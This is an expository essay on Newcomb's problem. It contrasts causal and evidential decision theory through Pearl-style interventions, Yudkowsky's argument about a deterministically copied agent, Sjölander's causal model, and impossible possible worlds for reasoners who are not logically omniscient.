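# The Knowably Inconsistent World in Causal Decision Theory's Answer to Newcomb's Problem

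## Newcomb's problem with a copied agent

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). The problem divided decision theorists into causal theorists, who hold that an agent should judge an act by what it causes, and evidential theorists, who hold that an agent should judge it by what it is evidence for.

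Much of the dispute has been about which choice is right. Yudkowsky (2010) takes a side in *Timeless Decision Theory*, but he also examines how causal theorists reason. To reject an act, they have to imagine what would happen if they performed it, and he argues that in one version of Newcomb's problem the world they imagine contradicts itself.

### The game and the dominance argument

A being called the Predictor sets two boxes before a player. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-box) or take both (two-box). Before the player chooses, the Predictor forecasts his choice. It puts the million in the opaque box if it expects him to one-box and leaves that box empty if it expects him to two-box. Then it departs, and nothing the player does can change the contents. In Yudkowsky's telling, the player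 has already watched a thousand such games, in which some people one-boxed and others two-boxed, and the Predictor was right every time.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Decision theorists call the argument for two-boxing dominance reasoning. If the opaque box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Either way, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, and the player's choice does not affect whether the box is full. Yudkowsky adds a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind but cannot signal to the player. Whatever she sees, she knows that he would leave with more money if he took both boxes.

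Without the proviso about influence, dominance reasoning leads to absurd choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail the exam. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. The player in Newcomb's problem doesn't make this mistake, because the Predictor has finished its work before he acts.

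One-boxers reply that everyone who took one box went home with a million dollars, while everyone who took both went home with a thousand. Causal theorists accept this, but usually answer that the Predictor has set up a game that rewards irrationality.

### Two rules for expected utility

Both camps accept that an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They disagree about the probability. Write *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome and *u(o)* for how much the agent values that outcome. Then the two rules are:

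Evidential decision theory: EU(*a*) = Σₒ *u(o)* · P(*o* | *a*)

Causal decision theory: EU(*a*) = Σₒ *u(o)* · P(*o* | do(*a*))

P(*o* | *a*) is an ordinary conditional probability. To find it, the agent supposes he has learned that he performed *a* and revises his other beliefs to fit, including his beliefs about the past. To find P(*o* | do(*a*)), he changes only the act, holds fixed everything the act cannot affect, and works out what follows.

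English marks a similar difference with grammar. Yudkowsky's *Causal decision theories* uses a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is true, because we know that somebody shot him and would still know it if we learned that it wasn't Oswald. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim. To assess it, we take the world as it was just before the shot, change only Oswald's decision, and let events run from there. Anyone who thinks that Oswald acted alone will reject it.

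The same page gives a case in which the causal rule looks clearly better. In it, toxoplasmosis, an infection that cats often carry, makes people enjoy petting cats. In an experiment, 20 per cent of those who pet a kitten have the infection, against 10 per cent of those who do not, and the experimenters guarantee that the kitten is free of it. Under the evidential rule, the agent does not pet the kitten, because petting it would be evidence that he is infected. Under the causal rule he pets it, because doing so cannot give him the infection. Evidential theorists can reply that an agent who notices his own wish to pet the kitten already has this evidence, so petting it adds nothing, but cases of this type did a lot to win causal decision theory its following.

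Causal decision theorists have written their rule in several ways. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that the agent weigh each outcome by the probability of a conditional of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Lewis's 1981 version averages over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's act. These versions can give different recommendations in unusual cases, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they give the same one in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky's argument uses the version with do(*a*), which comes from work on causal graphs.

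### Seeing a wet pavement and making one

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each arrow running from a cause to its direct effect. Judea Pearl, whose book *Causality* (2000) is the standard treatment, has an example about a slippery pavement. The season affects how likely it is to rain and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. With a probability attached to every variable given its direct causes, the graph yields a probability for any complete state of affairs:

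P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet)

Someone who sees a wet pavement has reason to think it has been raining. We can infer causes from effects as well as effects from causes, so P(rain | wet) is higher than P(rain). Someone who empties a bucket over the pavement gets no such evidence, because he knows why it is wet.

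Pearl represents the bucket by an intervention, written do(wet). The modeller cuts every arrow that leads into "wet" and sets the variable by hand. In the formula this means striking out one factor, P(wet | rain, sprinkler), and leaving the others alone:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, slippery | do(wet)) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(slippery | wet)

Using the bucket does not change the probabilities of season, rain or sprinkler, so P(rain | do(wet)) = P(rain). It changes only the probability of slipperiness, which is an effect of the wetness.

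In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the player's state of mind early in the morning is a common cause of the Predictor's forecast, which determines the contents of the box, and of the player's act later in the morning. For an onlooker, the act is therefore good evidence about the box, and P(full | one-box) is close to 1. To evaluate one-boxing, the causal theorist cuts the arrow into his own act and sets the act directly. This leaves the probability that the box is full unchanged, because the contents lie on another branch of the graph: P(full | do(one-box)) = P(full). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states the contrast in the same terms when discussing Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour's suggestion that causal and evidential decision theorists disagree only over whether to regard an agent's options as interventions.

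That proposal has limits. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern points out that if an agent has "exotic evidence", meaning evidence about variables he takes to be causally downstream, the axioms of causal graphs do not require him to treat his intervention as independent of everything it does not affect. The player in the usual version of Newcomb's problem has no such evidence. For him the graph gives the same answer as the dominance argument, because P(full) is the same for both choices and two-boxing therefore comes out ahead by $1,000. This does not settle the value of P(full), which should be close to zero for a causal theorist who knows his own habits.

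### Algorithms, computations and instantiations

Unlike the discussion so far, Yudkowsky's objection depends on how the Predictor makes its forecast. It relies on distinguishing three things that people usually conflate when they talk about computers.

An algorithm is a general procedure, such as multiplication, whose output varies with its inputs. An abstract computation is an algorithm together with all of its inputs, such as 678 × 987. It has exactly one output, even if nobody has worked it out. An instantiation is a physical process that carries out an abstract computation, such as a calculator running, a person working with pencil and paper, or a pattern of activity in a brain. An instantiation is faithful if it runs without error.

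Yudkowsky illustrates this with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each about to multiply 678 by 987. You have checked every transistor in both and found no faults. You have not worked out the answer, but a reliable source tells you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168. You might then give even odds on which number each calculator will show. You would also put the chance of seeing 669,186 on both screens at one half, because you are certain that they will agree even though you don't know which number they will show. If you treated the screens like two coin tosses, you would put that chance at one in four. The calculators agree because they carry out the same computation. No signal passes between them, and they are too far apart for one to affect the other in time.

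The argument that follows is about computations, meaning algorithms run on particular inputs, and it would fail if it were about algorithms alone. Two calculators that both multiply can show different numbers if their inputs differ. Two people who both follow causal decision theory can likewise make different choices, because their memories and surroundings differ. Different outputs would contradict arithmetic only if the procedure and every input were the same.

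### The copy at 7AM

Yudkowsky's version of the Predictor meets that condition by construction. It requires a deterministic agent, which always makes the same choice given the same starting state and sensory inputs. It must also be possible to record and copy the agent's complete state. Human brains do not qualify, partly because heat adds noise to neurons. Yudkowsky imagines brains in which pseudo-random algorithms replace that noise, or a species whose minds have always run on copyable hardware. He calls the copied agent Andy and introduces Bob, a causal theorist who watches the game and then plays it himself. From here on, Bob is the agent who plays, and "the copy" is the simulation of him.

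The game then goes like this:

1. Bob enters an environment that the Predictor can reproduce exactly, down to everything he will see and hear.
2. At 7AM the Predictor copies Bob together with that environment.
3. The Predictor runs the copy. The copy hears a recording which announces that the opaque box has already received its contents, and he chooses one box or both.
4. If the copy one-boxed, the Predictor puts $1,000,000 in Bob's opaque box. If the copy two-boxed, it leaves the box empty.
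5. At 8AM Bob, who has heard the same recording, makes his own choice by pressing a button. That ends the experiment, and the money from whatever he took appears in his bank account outside.

The order of events that causal theorists rely on still holds. By 8AM the box is full or empty, and no physical effect runs back from Bob's button to the copy's choice. If Bob had committed at 6AM to one-boxing, a causal theorist would agree that his commitment helped fill the box, because the Predictor would have copied him with that commitment already made. The dispute is about what Bob should think after the copying is over.

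The new version explains why the Predictor succeeds. In the traditional story, its accuracy is a brute fact about its record, and some philosophers have doubted that such a being is even logically possible. In the new version, the Predictor forecasts Bob's choice by running his deliberation a second time, with the same procedure and inputs, so Bob and the copy are two instantiations of one abstract computation. Unless the hardware fails, the Predictor cannot be wrong about Bob, just as the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune cannot give different answers to the same problem. Yudkowsky does not think real predictors would need to be so exact, and he later relaxes the requirement, but he chose the exact copy because it makes the structure easiest to see.

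Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, had already discussed a similar case, observing that each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins faces a Newcomb problem. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated players each do better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If each player knows that the other thinks exactly as he does, his own cooperation is excellent evidence that the other will cooperate, but does not cause it. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, for the same reason it recommends two-boxing.

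Bob has watched the Predictor's earlier games. Each time he saw a stranger one-box, he used P(full | one-box) to conclude, correctly, that the stranger's box was full. When he makes his own choice at 8AM, he uses P(full | do(one-box)) instead, and judges that if he took only the opaque box, he would almost certainly find it empty.

Yudkowsky argues that in making this judgment, Bob imagines a world in which he one-boxes although his copy two-boxed, so a single abstract computation has two different outputs. Yudkowsky also argues that this world is knowably inconsistent, meaning that Bob can derive the contradiction from what he already believes when he imagines it.

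## How the causal agent computes the chance that the box is full

Bob reaches his judgment about the empty box by a short calculation on a causal graph with four variables: his state of mind at 7AM, the Predictor's forecast, the contents of the opaque box, and his act at 8AM.

- state of mind → forecast → box
- state of mind → act

Both branches start from the 7AM state because Bob and the copy each deliberate from it. No arrow runs from the act to the forecast or the box, because both come earlier. No arrow runs from the box to the act, because Bob cannot see inside the box.

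As with the wet pavement, the graph yields a probability for any complete course of events:

P(state, forecast, box, act) = P(state) · P(forecast | state) · P(box | forecast) · P(act | state)

### Cutting the arrow into the act

To evaluate one-boxing, Bob intervenes on his own act in the graph, an operation that the online essay *Decision theory* calls "surgery". He sets the act to "one-box" and strikes out the factor P(act | state):

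P(state, forecast, box | do(one-box)) = P(state) · P(forecast | state) · P(box | forecast)

To get the chance that the box is full, he adds up the right-hand side over every state of mind he might have been in at 7AM and every forecast it might have led to. The act no longer appears on that side, so the sum is just P(full). The same steps for two-boxing give the same sum:

P(full | do(one-box)) = P(full | do(two-box)) = P(full)

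*Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern 2016) makes it clearer what kind of event do(one-box) is by writing this another way, with an added variable for the intervention itself. When the variable's value is "no intervention", the state of mind determines the act as usual. Each of its other values forces a particular act. It must have no direct effect on anything in the graph except the act, and it must be independent of the act's ordinary causes.

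The only path from the new variable to the box is then intervention → act ← state → forecast → box. Because two arrows meet at the act, the rules for causal graphs imply that this path carries no information unless we have separately observed the act or one of its effects. Bob therefore learns nothing about the box if he learns only that an intervention will force him to one-box. If no intervention is involved, learning that he will one-box gives him strong evidence about the box, because the act is then a sign of his state of mind.

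So do(one-box) describes an act whose source is independent of Bob's state at 7AM. Random assignment in a clinical trial is an act of this kind. Yudkowsky points out that researchers assign treatments by coin toss because a doctor's choice might depend on how ill each patient looks, which would bias the comparison. Bob's act at 8AM comes from the state that the Predictor copied, so when he treats his choice as an intervention, he assumes an independence that a researcher would have to arrange. Causal theorists have a reason to assume it, since they want to count only what the act causes, and Stern finds that modelling decisions as interventions gives the verdicts they want.

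### Why the answer is near zero for Bob

Yudkowsky gives the past games some simple numbers. Half the earlier players one-boxed, half two-boxed, and the Predictor was right about all of them:

| Share of past games | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Player one-boxed | 50% | 0% |
| Player two-boxed | 0% | 50% |

From this record, P(full | one-box) = 0.50 / 0.50 = 1. Yudkowsky treats the figure as slightly below 1, because a careful reasoner never assigns a probability he could not later revise. He also notes that the record must include both one-boxers and two-boxers. If everyone had one-boxed, a Predictor that put a million dollars in every box without forecasting anything would also have had a perfect record.

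Suppose Bob applies the surgery to a player he knows nothing about. P(full | do(one-box)) equals P(full), which is 0.5 because half the boxes in this record were full. So cutting the arrow does not by itself make the probability close to zero.

That figure comes from what Bob knows about himself. He is a causal theorist, he knows that causal theorists two-box, and he knows that the Predictor can tell. So he is almost certain that his state at 7AM was one that leads to two-boxing, that the copy two-boxed, and that the box is empty. He includes all of this in P(state) before he cuts any causal links. A reply beneath *Decision theory* describes the same order, in which the agent first takes in all its information and only then treats its act as unrelated to everything except the act's effects.

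Suppose Bob is 99 per cent sure that he was in a two-boxing state at 7AM. With an exact copy, the box is full only if he was in a one-boxing state, so P(full | do(one-box)) = P(full) = 0.01. But the same beliefs give a conditional probability of P(full | one-box) = 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, because the chance that he one-boxes and the box is full is 0.01, and the chance that he one-boxes at all is also 0.01.

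| Chance that the box is full | If he one-boxes | If he two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, any player | 1 | 0 |
| Intervention, player picked at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intervention, Bob at 99 per cent | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If Bob were completely certain of two-boxing, P(full | one-box) would be 0 / 0, which is undefined under the usual definition of conditional probability. P(full | do(one-box)) would still be zero. The causal rule is convenient here because it lets an agent evaluate an act he is sure he will not perform.

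### A gap of $1,000 for every q

Write *q* for Bob's probability that the box is full, and suppose that he values money in proportion to its amount. Then:

EU(one-box) = 1,000,000*q* + 0 · (1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q*

EU(two-box) = 1,001,000*q* + 1,000 · (1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *q* is. David Lewis's version of the theory gives the same result by way of "dependency hypotheses", which are complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about depend on what he does. With *C(K)* for the agent's confidence in a hypothesis *K*, and *V(a, K)* for the value of doing *a* if *K* is true, his formula is:

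EU(*a*) = Σ_K *C(K)* · *V(a, K)*

Bob gives confidence *q* to the hypothesis that the box is full whatever he does, and 1 − *q* to the hypothesis that it is empty whatever he does. Since this confidence, *C(K)*, does not vary with the act, he uses the same *q* in both sums.

Yudkowsky describes a case in which a causal agent's choice depends on *q*. The Predictor has filled the box on 63 of 100 earlier occasions, and a causal agent who goes by this rate sets *q* at 0.63. The agent has a third button besides the usual two, which takes both boxes and places a $100 side bet that returns $500 if the box is full. The bet's expected profit is 500*q* − 100 dollars, which is positive whenever *q* is above 0.2. At 0.63 the agent expects to gain $215 from the bet, so he presses the third button.

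The Predictor will have foreseen that Bob takes both boxes, so the opaque box is empty, he loses the bet, and he leaves with $900. If he had used what he knew about his own habits, he would have put *q* near zero, turned the bet down and kept his $1,000. A causal theorist who wants to bet sensibly needs a good forecast of his own choice before he makes it. That is why a near-zero *q* is right for Bob, even though he would take both boxes whatever the value of *q*.

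### Counting the mismatched worlds

With an exact copy, *q* is also Bob's probability that his copy one-boxed. Call a world mismatched if Bob's act in it differs from the copy's. Two of the four cells in the payoff table are mismatched:

| | Copy one-boxed, box full (probability *q*) | Copy two-boxed, box empty (probability 1 − *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| do(one-box) | match, $1,000,000 | mismatch, $0 |
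| do(two-box) | mismatch, $1,001,000 | match, $1,000 |

When Bob evaluates one-boxing, he gives weight 1 − *q* to a mismatched world. When he evaluates two-boxing, he gives weight *q* to one. The two weights always add up to 1. (The total is a tally across two calculations, so it is not itself the probability of anything.) Some sample values:

| *q* | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Mismatched weight, do(one-box) | Mismatched weight, do(two-box) |
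|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.63 | $630,000 | $631,000 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Changing *q* moves the weight on the mismatched worlds from one option to the other but never removes it. If a causal theorist knows he will two-box, nearly all of that weight falls on one-boxing, the option he rejects, and he correctly expects to get about $1,000 from two-boxing.

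An agent at the other end of the scale has always one-boxed and is almost sure that his copy did too, but he now works out his choice by the causal rule. He sets *q* at 0.99 and expects $991,000 from two-boxing. Nearly all of that comes from a world in which his copy took one box and he takes two. If he two-boxes, his copy will have reasoned the same way and done the same, so he will get $1,000. Here the mismatch is in the option he chooses, so his forecast is wrong as well.

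The conditional calculation gives no weight to worlds where Bob and his copy choose differently. Given that Bob one-boxes, his copy also one-boxed, so he gets $1,000,000. Given that he two-boxes, his copy also two-boxed, so he gets $1,000.

The dominance argument needs the other two cells because each of its two comparisons is between a matched world and a mismatched one. Anyone who refuses to consider mismatched worlds can't make either comparison, and so can't use the $1,000 advantage as a reason to take both boxes. This is why it matters so much whether mismatched worlds are contradictory, as Yudkowsky claims.

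### Setting the act to what it would have been anyway

There is a reason why the two weights add up to exactly 1, and it has to do with a general property of interventions. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states it for any two variables V₁ and V₂. Write V₂(v₁) for the value V₂ would take if an intervention set V₁ to v₁. Then:

if V₁ = v₁, then V₂(v₁) = V₂

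If we set a variable to the value it would have had anyway, every other variable keeps its value too. Statisticians call this consistency, a technical term unrelated to freedom from contradiction. If the sprinkler is already on and someone forces the switch to "on", the pavement is as wet as before. Sjölander finds the same idea in Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper, where they say that if I actually do something, then of all the worlds in which I do it, the one most like the actual world is the actual world itself.

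Suppose Bob actually two-boxes. By consistency, do(two-box) takes him to the actual world, where the copy two-boxed, the box is empty and he gets $1,000. Cutting the act off from its causes cannot make the causal calculation wrong here, because the act has the value its causes would have given it. There is no such guarantee for do(one-box), which sets the act to a value it does not actually have while leaving the copy's choice unchanged.

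If Bob is unsure what he will do, the same thing holds within each possibility he considers. In any world that respects the set-up, the copy did what Bob is going to do, so one of the two interventions on his act changes nothing and the other creates a mismatch. Each world therefore counts once in the tally. The mismatch comes from do(two-box) in worlds where the copy one-boxed, which have total probability *q*, and from do(one-box) in worlds where the copy two-boxed, which have total probability 1 − *q*.

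Consistency concerns only the values of variables, not the arrows between them. Pearl's firing squad example, which Stern uses, shows the difference. A captain signals, two soldiers fire because of the signal, and the prisoner dies. Suppose an intervention makes one of the soldiers fire, which he was going to do anyway. Everyone does what they did before, but his shot no longer depends on the signal. If the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would still have died, whereas without the intervention he would have lived.

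Stern discusses Rachel Briggs's extension of the causal-graph account to conditionals that contain other conditionals. Briggs showed that the extended account conflicts with the standard theories of counterfactuals, in which every world counts as one of the worlds closest to itself. Newcomb's problem doesn't need this extension. Bob asks how much money he would get if he took one box, which is a plain conditional, and consistency holds for plain conditionals.

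Sjölander concludes more from consistency than it supports. In his framework, an "agent" is a specification of all the background conditions, which fixes every variable, including the act. He argues that it makes little sense to separate causal from evidential utility for a single agent, because an act yields the same utility whether an intervention or the agent's own choice produced it. This is true of the act the agent performs. But if Bob's full specification leads him to two-box, that same Bob never one-boxes by his own choice, so there is no such outcome to compare with the result of do(one-box).

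### Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem

Sjölander's paper also contains a full causal model of the game. He sets *A* to 1 if the agent two-boxes and to 0 if he one-boxes, and *Y* to 1 if the Predictor forecasts two-boxing and to 0 otherwise. The small prize is *x* and the large one is *z*. The agent's winnings are then:

U = *x*A + *z*(1 − Y)

His graph, like Bob's, has no arrow between act and forecast in either direction. An intervention on the act therefore does not change *Y*, and two-boxing is worth exactly *x* more than one-boxing, whatever the probability of either forecast. Bob makes the same calculation, with *x* = $1,000 and *q* as the probability that *Y* is 0.

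The evidential agent in this model one-boxes if

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) > *x*/*z*

With the usual prizes, *x*/*z* is one in a thousand. If the Predictor is equally good at spotting both types of player, it needs to be right just over 50.05 per cent of the time.

Sjölander's main addition is an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the forecast. His Predictor may detect things the theory influences, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity. This lets him ask what it means for one decision theory to do better than another, a question he thinks much of the literature has skipped. He takes the position of a policy-maker who wants the highest average winnings and could make everyone follow a given theory, for instance through education.

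Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the policy-maker imposes causal instead of evidential decision theory. Causal agents gain an extra *x* from the transparent box and lose *z*Δ on average from the opaque one, so causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory if Δ is less than *x*/*z* and worse if Δ is greater. Causal agents come out $1,000 ahead if the choice of theory has no effect on the forecast (Δ = 0), and evidential agents come out $999,000 ahead if it determines the forecast (Δ = 1).

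Elsewhere in the paper, Sjölander proves that causal decision theory never does worse than evidential decision theory by this measure, provided that the agents' models are correct and that the choice of theory affects their winnings only through their acts. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet the second condition, because the choice of theory also affects the winnings through the forecast. He also proposes personal decision theory, in which each agent maximises his own expected winnings instead of the population's average. Agents who follow it also take both boxes, and under his assumptions they earn the same as agents who follow causal decision theory.

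In the game with the copy, Δ depends on when the policy-maker converts Bob. If the conversion comes before 7AM, the copy inherits the new theory and Δ is 1. If it comes after 7AM, it is too late to affect the copy and Δ is 0. Causal theorists can accept both results without changing their minds about what to do at 8AM, for the same reason that they accept the value of a commitment made at 6AM. Sjölander's measure ranks theories by what happens when someone intervenes on the theory, while Bob at 8AM is computing what happens when someone intervenes on the act. For an intervention on the act, the model gives the same result as Bob's calculation.

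### One-boxing with an empty box

When Bob sets *q* near zero and evaluates one-boxing, almost all the weight goes to a single world, which he would describe as "I one-box and the box is empty". With the details of the set-up filled in, the following is true there:

- At 7AM the Predictor copied Bob and his surroundings exactly.
- The copy heard the recording, deliberated and took both boxes.
- The Predictor followed its rule and left the opaque box empty.
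- At 8AM Bob, starting from the same state and hearing the same recording, takes only the opaque box.
- Bob and the copy are both carrying out the same abstract computation, on hardware that runs without error.
- Bob's bank account receives nothing.

The intervention changed Bob's act, and his winnings changed with it. Everything else comes from his beliefs about the actual game.

Such a list would be unremarkable with a different kind of Predictor. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyses a Predictor that sorts players into categories. If Bob one-boxes in that game when the box is empty, he has acted unlike most people of his type. According to the paper, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares seem to have a very different method in mind, in which the Predictor builds an accurate model of the agent that includes the agent's decision procedure.

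Bob's four-variable graph is the same whether the Predictor ran his deliberation a second time or merely noted that he subscribes to a philosophy journal. In both cases, arrows run from his state of mind to the forecast and to his act. None of the four variables stands for the output of the computation that Bob and the copy share. He can therefore cut the arrow into his act, set the act to "one-box" and conclude that the box is empty without considering what that computation outputs.

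## The contradiction in the imagined world and why the agent can see it

Yudkowsky argues in a few sentences that the world in which Bob one-boxes and gets nothing is inconsistent. Spelled out, his argument has four premises, and a causal theorist who rejects the conclusion must reject one of them.

### The four premises

1. Bob and the copy carry out the same abstract computation. Call it C.
2. Both run without error, so each does whatever his computation outputs.
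3. An abstract computation has exactly one output.
4. In the imagined world, Bob one-boxes and the copy two-boxed.

By premises 1 and 2, Bob's act and the copy's act are both outputs of C. By premise 4, Bob one-boxes and the copy two-boxed. So C outputs both "one-box" and "two-box", which contradicts premise 3.

The argument needs all four premises, because any three of them can be true together:

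| Premise given up | How the other three can all be true |
|---|---|
| 1 | The copy heard a slightly different recording, so the two computations had different inputs |
| 2 | A stray particle hits Bob's hardware at 8AM, and he presses a button that C did not select |
| 3 | C contains a genuinely random step, which came out one way for the copy and another way for Bob |
| 4 | Bob does what the copy did |

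Premise 3 is a matter of definition, because if C contained a random step, it would not be an abstract computation in the sense defined earlier. This is why Yudkowsky needs a deterministic agent. He calls the premise an underlying assumption of his paper and adds that nobody has yet found a place where 2 + 2 = 5.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the actual game. Bob carries them over into the imagined world because his intervention changes only his act and what follows from it. A causal theorist may want to give up premise 2 inside the imagined world, but Bob's calculation includes no hardware fault. Premise 4 comes from the calculation. Bob's act is set by the intervention do(one-box), and he infers the copy's act from his beliefs about himself. When he sets P(full | do(one-box)) at 0.01, he gives the other 99 per cent of the weight to worlds that fit premise 4.

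Most interventions do not lead to contradictions. If someone empties a bucket over the pavement in a drought, the pavement is wet although it hasn't rained, which is consistent. The weather affects the pavement through a physical process, and we can imagine bypassing that process. Bob and his copy also have a physical connection, through the state that the Predictor copied at 7AM, and Bob can imagine cutting it. But they would still be running the same computation, which has only one answer.

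### Two screens and one product

The calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune show what is special about this connection. While you know only the two candidate answers to 678 × 987, your probabilities for the screens should look like this:

| | Neptune shows 669,186 | Neptune shows 669,168 |
|---|---|---|
| Mongolia shows 669,186 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mongolia shows 669,168 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the screens were independent, every cell would be 0.25, and the chance of a disagreement would be one half instead of the correct value, zero.

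Yudkowsky uses bets to show that this difference matters. You might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, and another $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Neptune shows 669,168. But you should not pay even 10 cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen, because they can't. Someone who treated the screens as independent would value that ticket at $25.

He would also turn down a sure profit. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168. One of these will happen whichever number is the right answer, so the buyer would make 10 cents. But someone who assumed the two were independent would put the chance of winning at 0.75 and value the ticket at about $1.58.

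Correlations between distant events usually disappear once we know enough about their common causes. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, two people, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, receive sealed envelopes that contain the same number from 1 to 6. Each rolls a die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. If you know only that the total in Mongolia is 10, you can infer that the envelopes contain at least a 4, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5. Once you have seen the number in the envelope, you can learn nothing more about the total on Neptune from the total in Mongolia. Statisticians say that the number "screens off" one total from the other.

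The calculators may also have a common cause, such as the factory that made them. But you have already inspected both machines, so learning about the factory would add nothing. The screens are still perfectly correlated as far as you can tell, because the only thing you don't know is the answer to a multiplication, which both will show.

According to Yudkowsky, causal theorists explain the match between the agent and his copy by their common cause, the state at 7AM, but he had not seen anyone ask whether knowing that state would screen off one from the other. Suppose Bob knew his 7AM state down to the last neuron but had not worked out which choice it would lead to, and thought each equally likely. The four-variable graph treats the act and the forecast as independent once the state is known, so it would give a probability of 0.25 to the combination of one-boxing and a forecast of two-boxing,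 even without any intervention. The graph avoids this mistake only if "state of mind" already means "a state that leads to one-boxing" or "a state that leads to two-boxing", which includes the answer Bob hasn't worked out.

We can intervene on a calculator's screen without any contradiction. If someone paints 669,168 over the screen in Mongolia, the screen on Neptune stays as it was, so:

P(Neptune shows 669,186 | do(Mongolia shows 669,168)) = 0.5

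This is correct, because the painted screen no longer shows what the machine behind it computed. We would get a contradiction if we also assumed that both machines are working properly and that each screen shows its machine's answer. Bob's imagined world includes the equivalent of both assumptions.

### Worlds for people who do not know every theorem

Philosophers call a reasoner logically omniscient if he knows every logical consequence of what he knows. Such a reasoner would know the value of 678 × 987 as soon as he understood the question, so he would have no use for probabilities about it. The rest of us lack this ability, and Yudkowsky treats probabilities over the results of computations as a way to manage without it.

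Some statisticians object that 678 × 987 is a fixed number, so it makes no sense to give it a probability. Yudkowsky replies with a forced choice. Either you will be shot if the product is 669,186, or you will be shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. He thinks a sensible person who had no time to do the multiplication would bet on the product. That is to treat the chance of 669,186 as about a half, which is much better than the 15 in 16 chance of dying by the coin. (The product is in fact 669,186, so this person would be shot. It was still the better bet given what he knew.)

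The standard theory of knowledge, which Jaakko Hintikka developed in 1962, cannot represent this kind of ignorance. It says that a person knows something if it is true in every possible world that his knowledge leaves open. When he looks out of the window and sees rain, he rules out the worlds in which it is dry. But a theorem of arithmetic is true in every possible world, so the theory implies that everyone knows every theorem. *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (Hintikka 1989, first published in 1975) addresses this objection.

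Hintikka's solution, as Jago (2006) explains in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, was to drop the assumption that every world a person considers possible is logically possible. People who have not worked out all the consequences of what they know have to reckon with options "which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". Hintikka called these impossible possible worlds.

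He also explained precisely how a contradiction can stay hidden. He compared a world to an urn of individuals, and each use of "everyone" or "someone" in a sentence to a draw from that urn. In an ordinary world, the same individuals are available at every draw, but in an impossible possible world, some can disappear between draws.

Suppose the urn contains only Ann, who knows both herself and Ben, and Ben, who knows only himself. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" is false, because Ben knows nobody who knows Ann. Checking this takes three draws. If Ann disappears before the third draw, the sentence comes out true, because Ben knows himself and now knows everyone who is left. A person who can only follow sentences two draws deep would not notice anything wrong, so in Hintikka's theory this world is one of the possibilities he has to consider.

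Yudkowsky cites Max Cresswell, who introduced a similar idea in 1970. In Cresswell's "nonclassical worlds", words such as "and" and "not" can have different meanings, so a sentence that would be a contradiction in our language can be true there. Cresswell conceded that this doesn't show how a contradiction could be true, just as calling birds "pigs" doesn't show how pigs could fly. Jago objects that the account misdescribes what people are ignorant of. First-year logic students often fail to recognise a logical truth although they know exactly what "and" and "not" mean. He argues that we need worlds in which impossible things really happen to represent their ignorance.

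Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, brings impossible possible worlds into decision theory. He imagines offering someone a choice between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1, and otherwise contains $200. Suppose that the digit is not a 1. Then the box contains $200 in every consistent state of the world, so the usual theory treats it as a guaranteed $200 and predicts that any rational person will take it. A cautious person who has not calculated the digit might well prefer the $100. To represent this person's doubt, we have to include a state in which the digit is a 1, even though that state contradicts the rules of arithmetic.

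Lipman doesn't think we should include every impossible state we can describe. If people could bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, there would be at least 100,000 states to consider, although only one of them is possible. Lipman also asks what could justify including a state in which 200 × 1 is not 200. If the formula for the money in the box were 200 × 1, a person who understood multiplication but doubted that the box contained $200 would have to allow for such a state.

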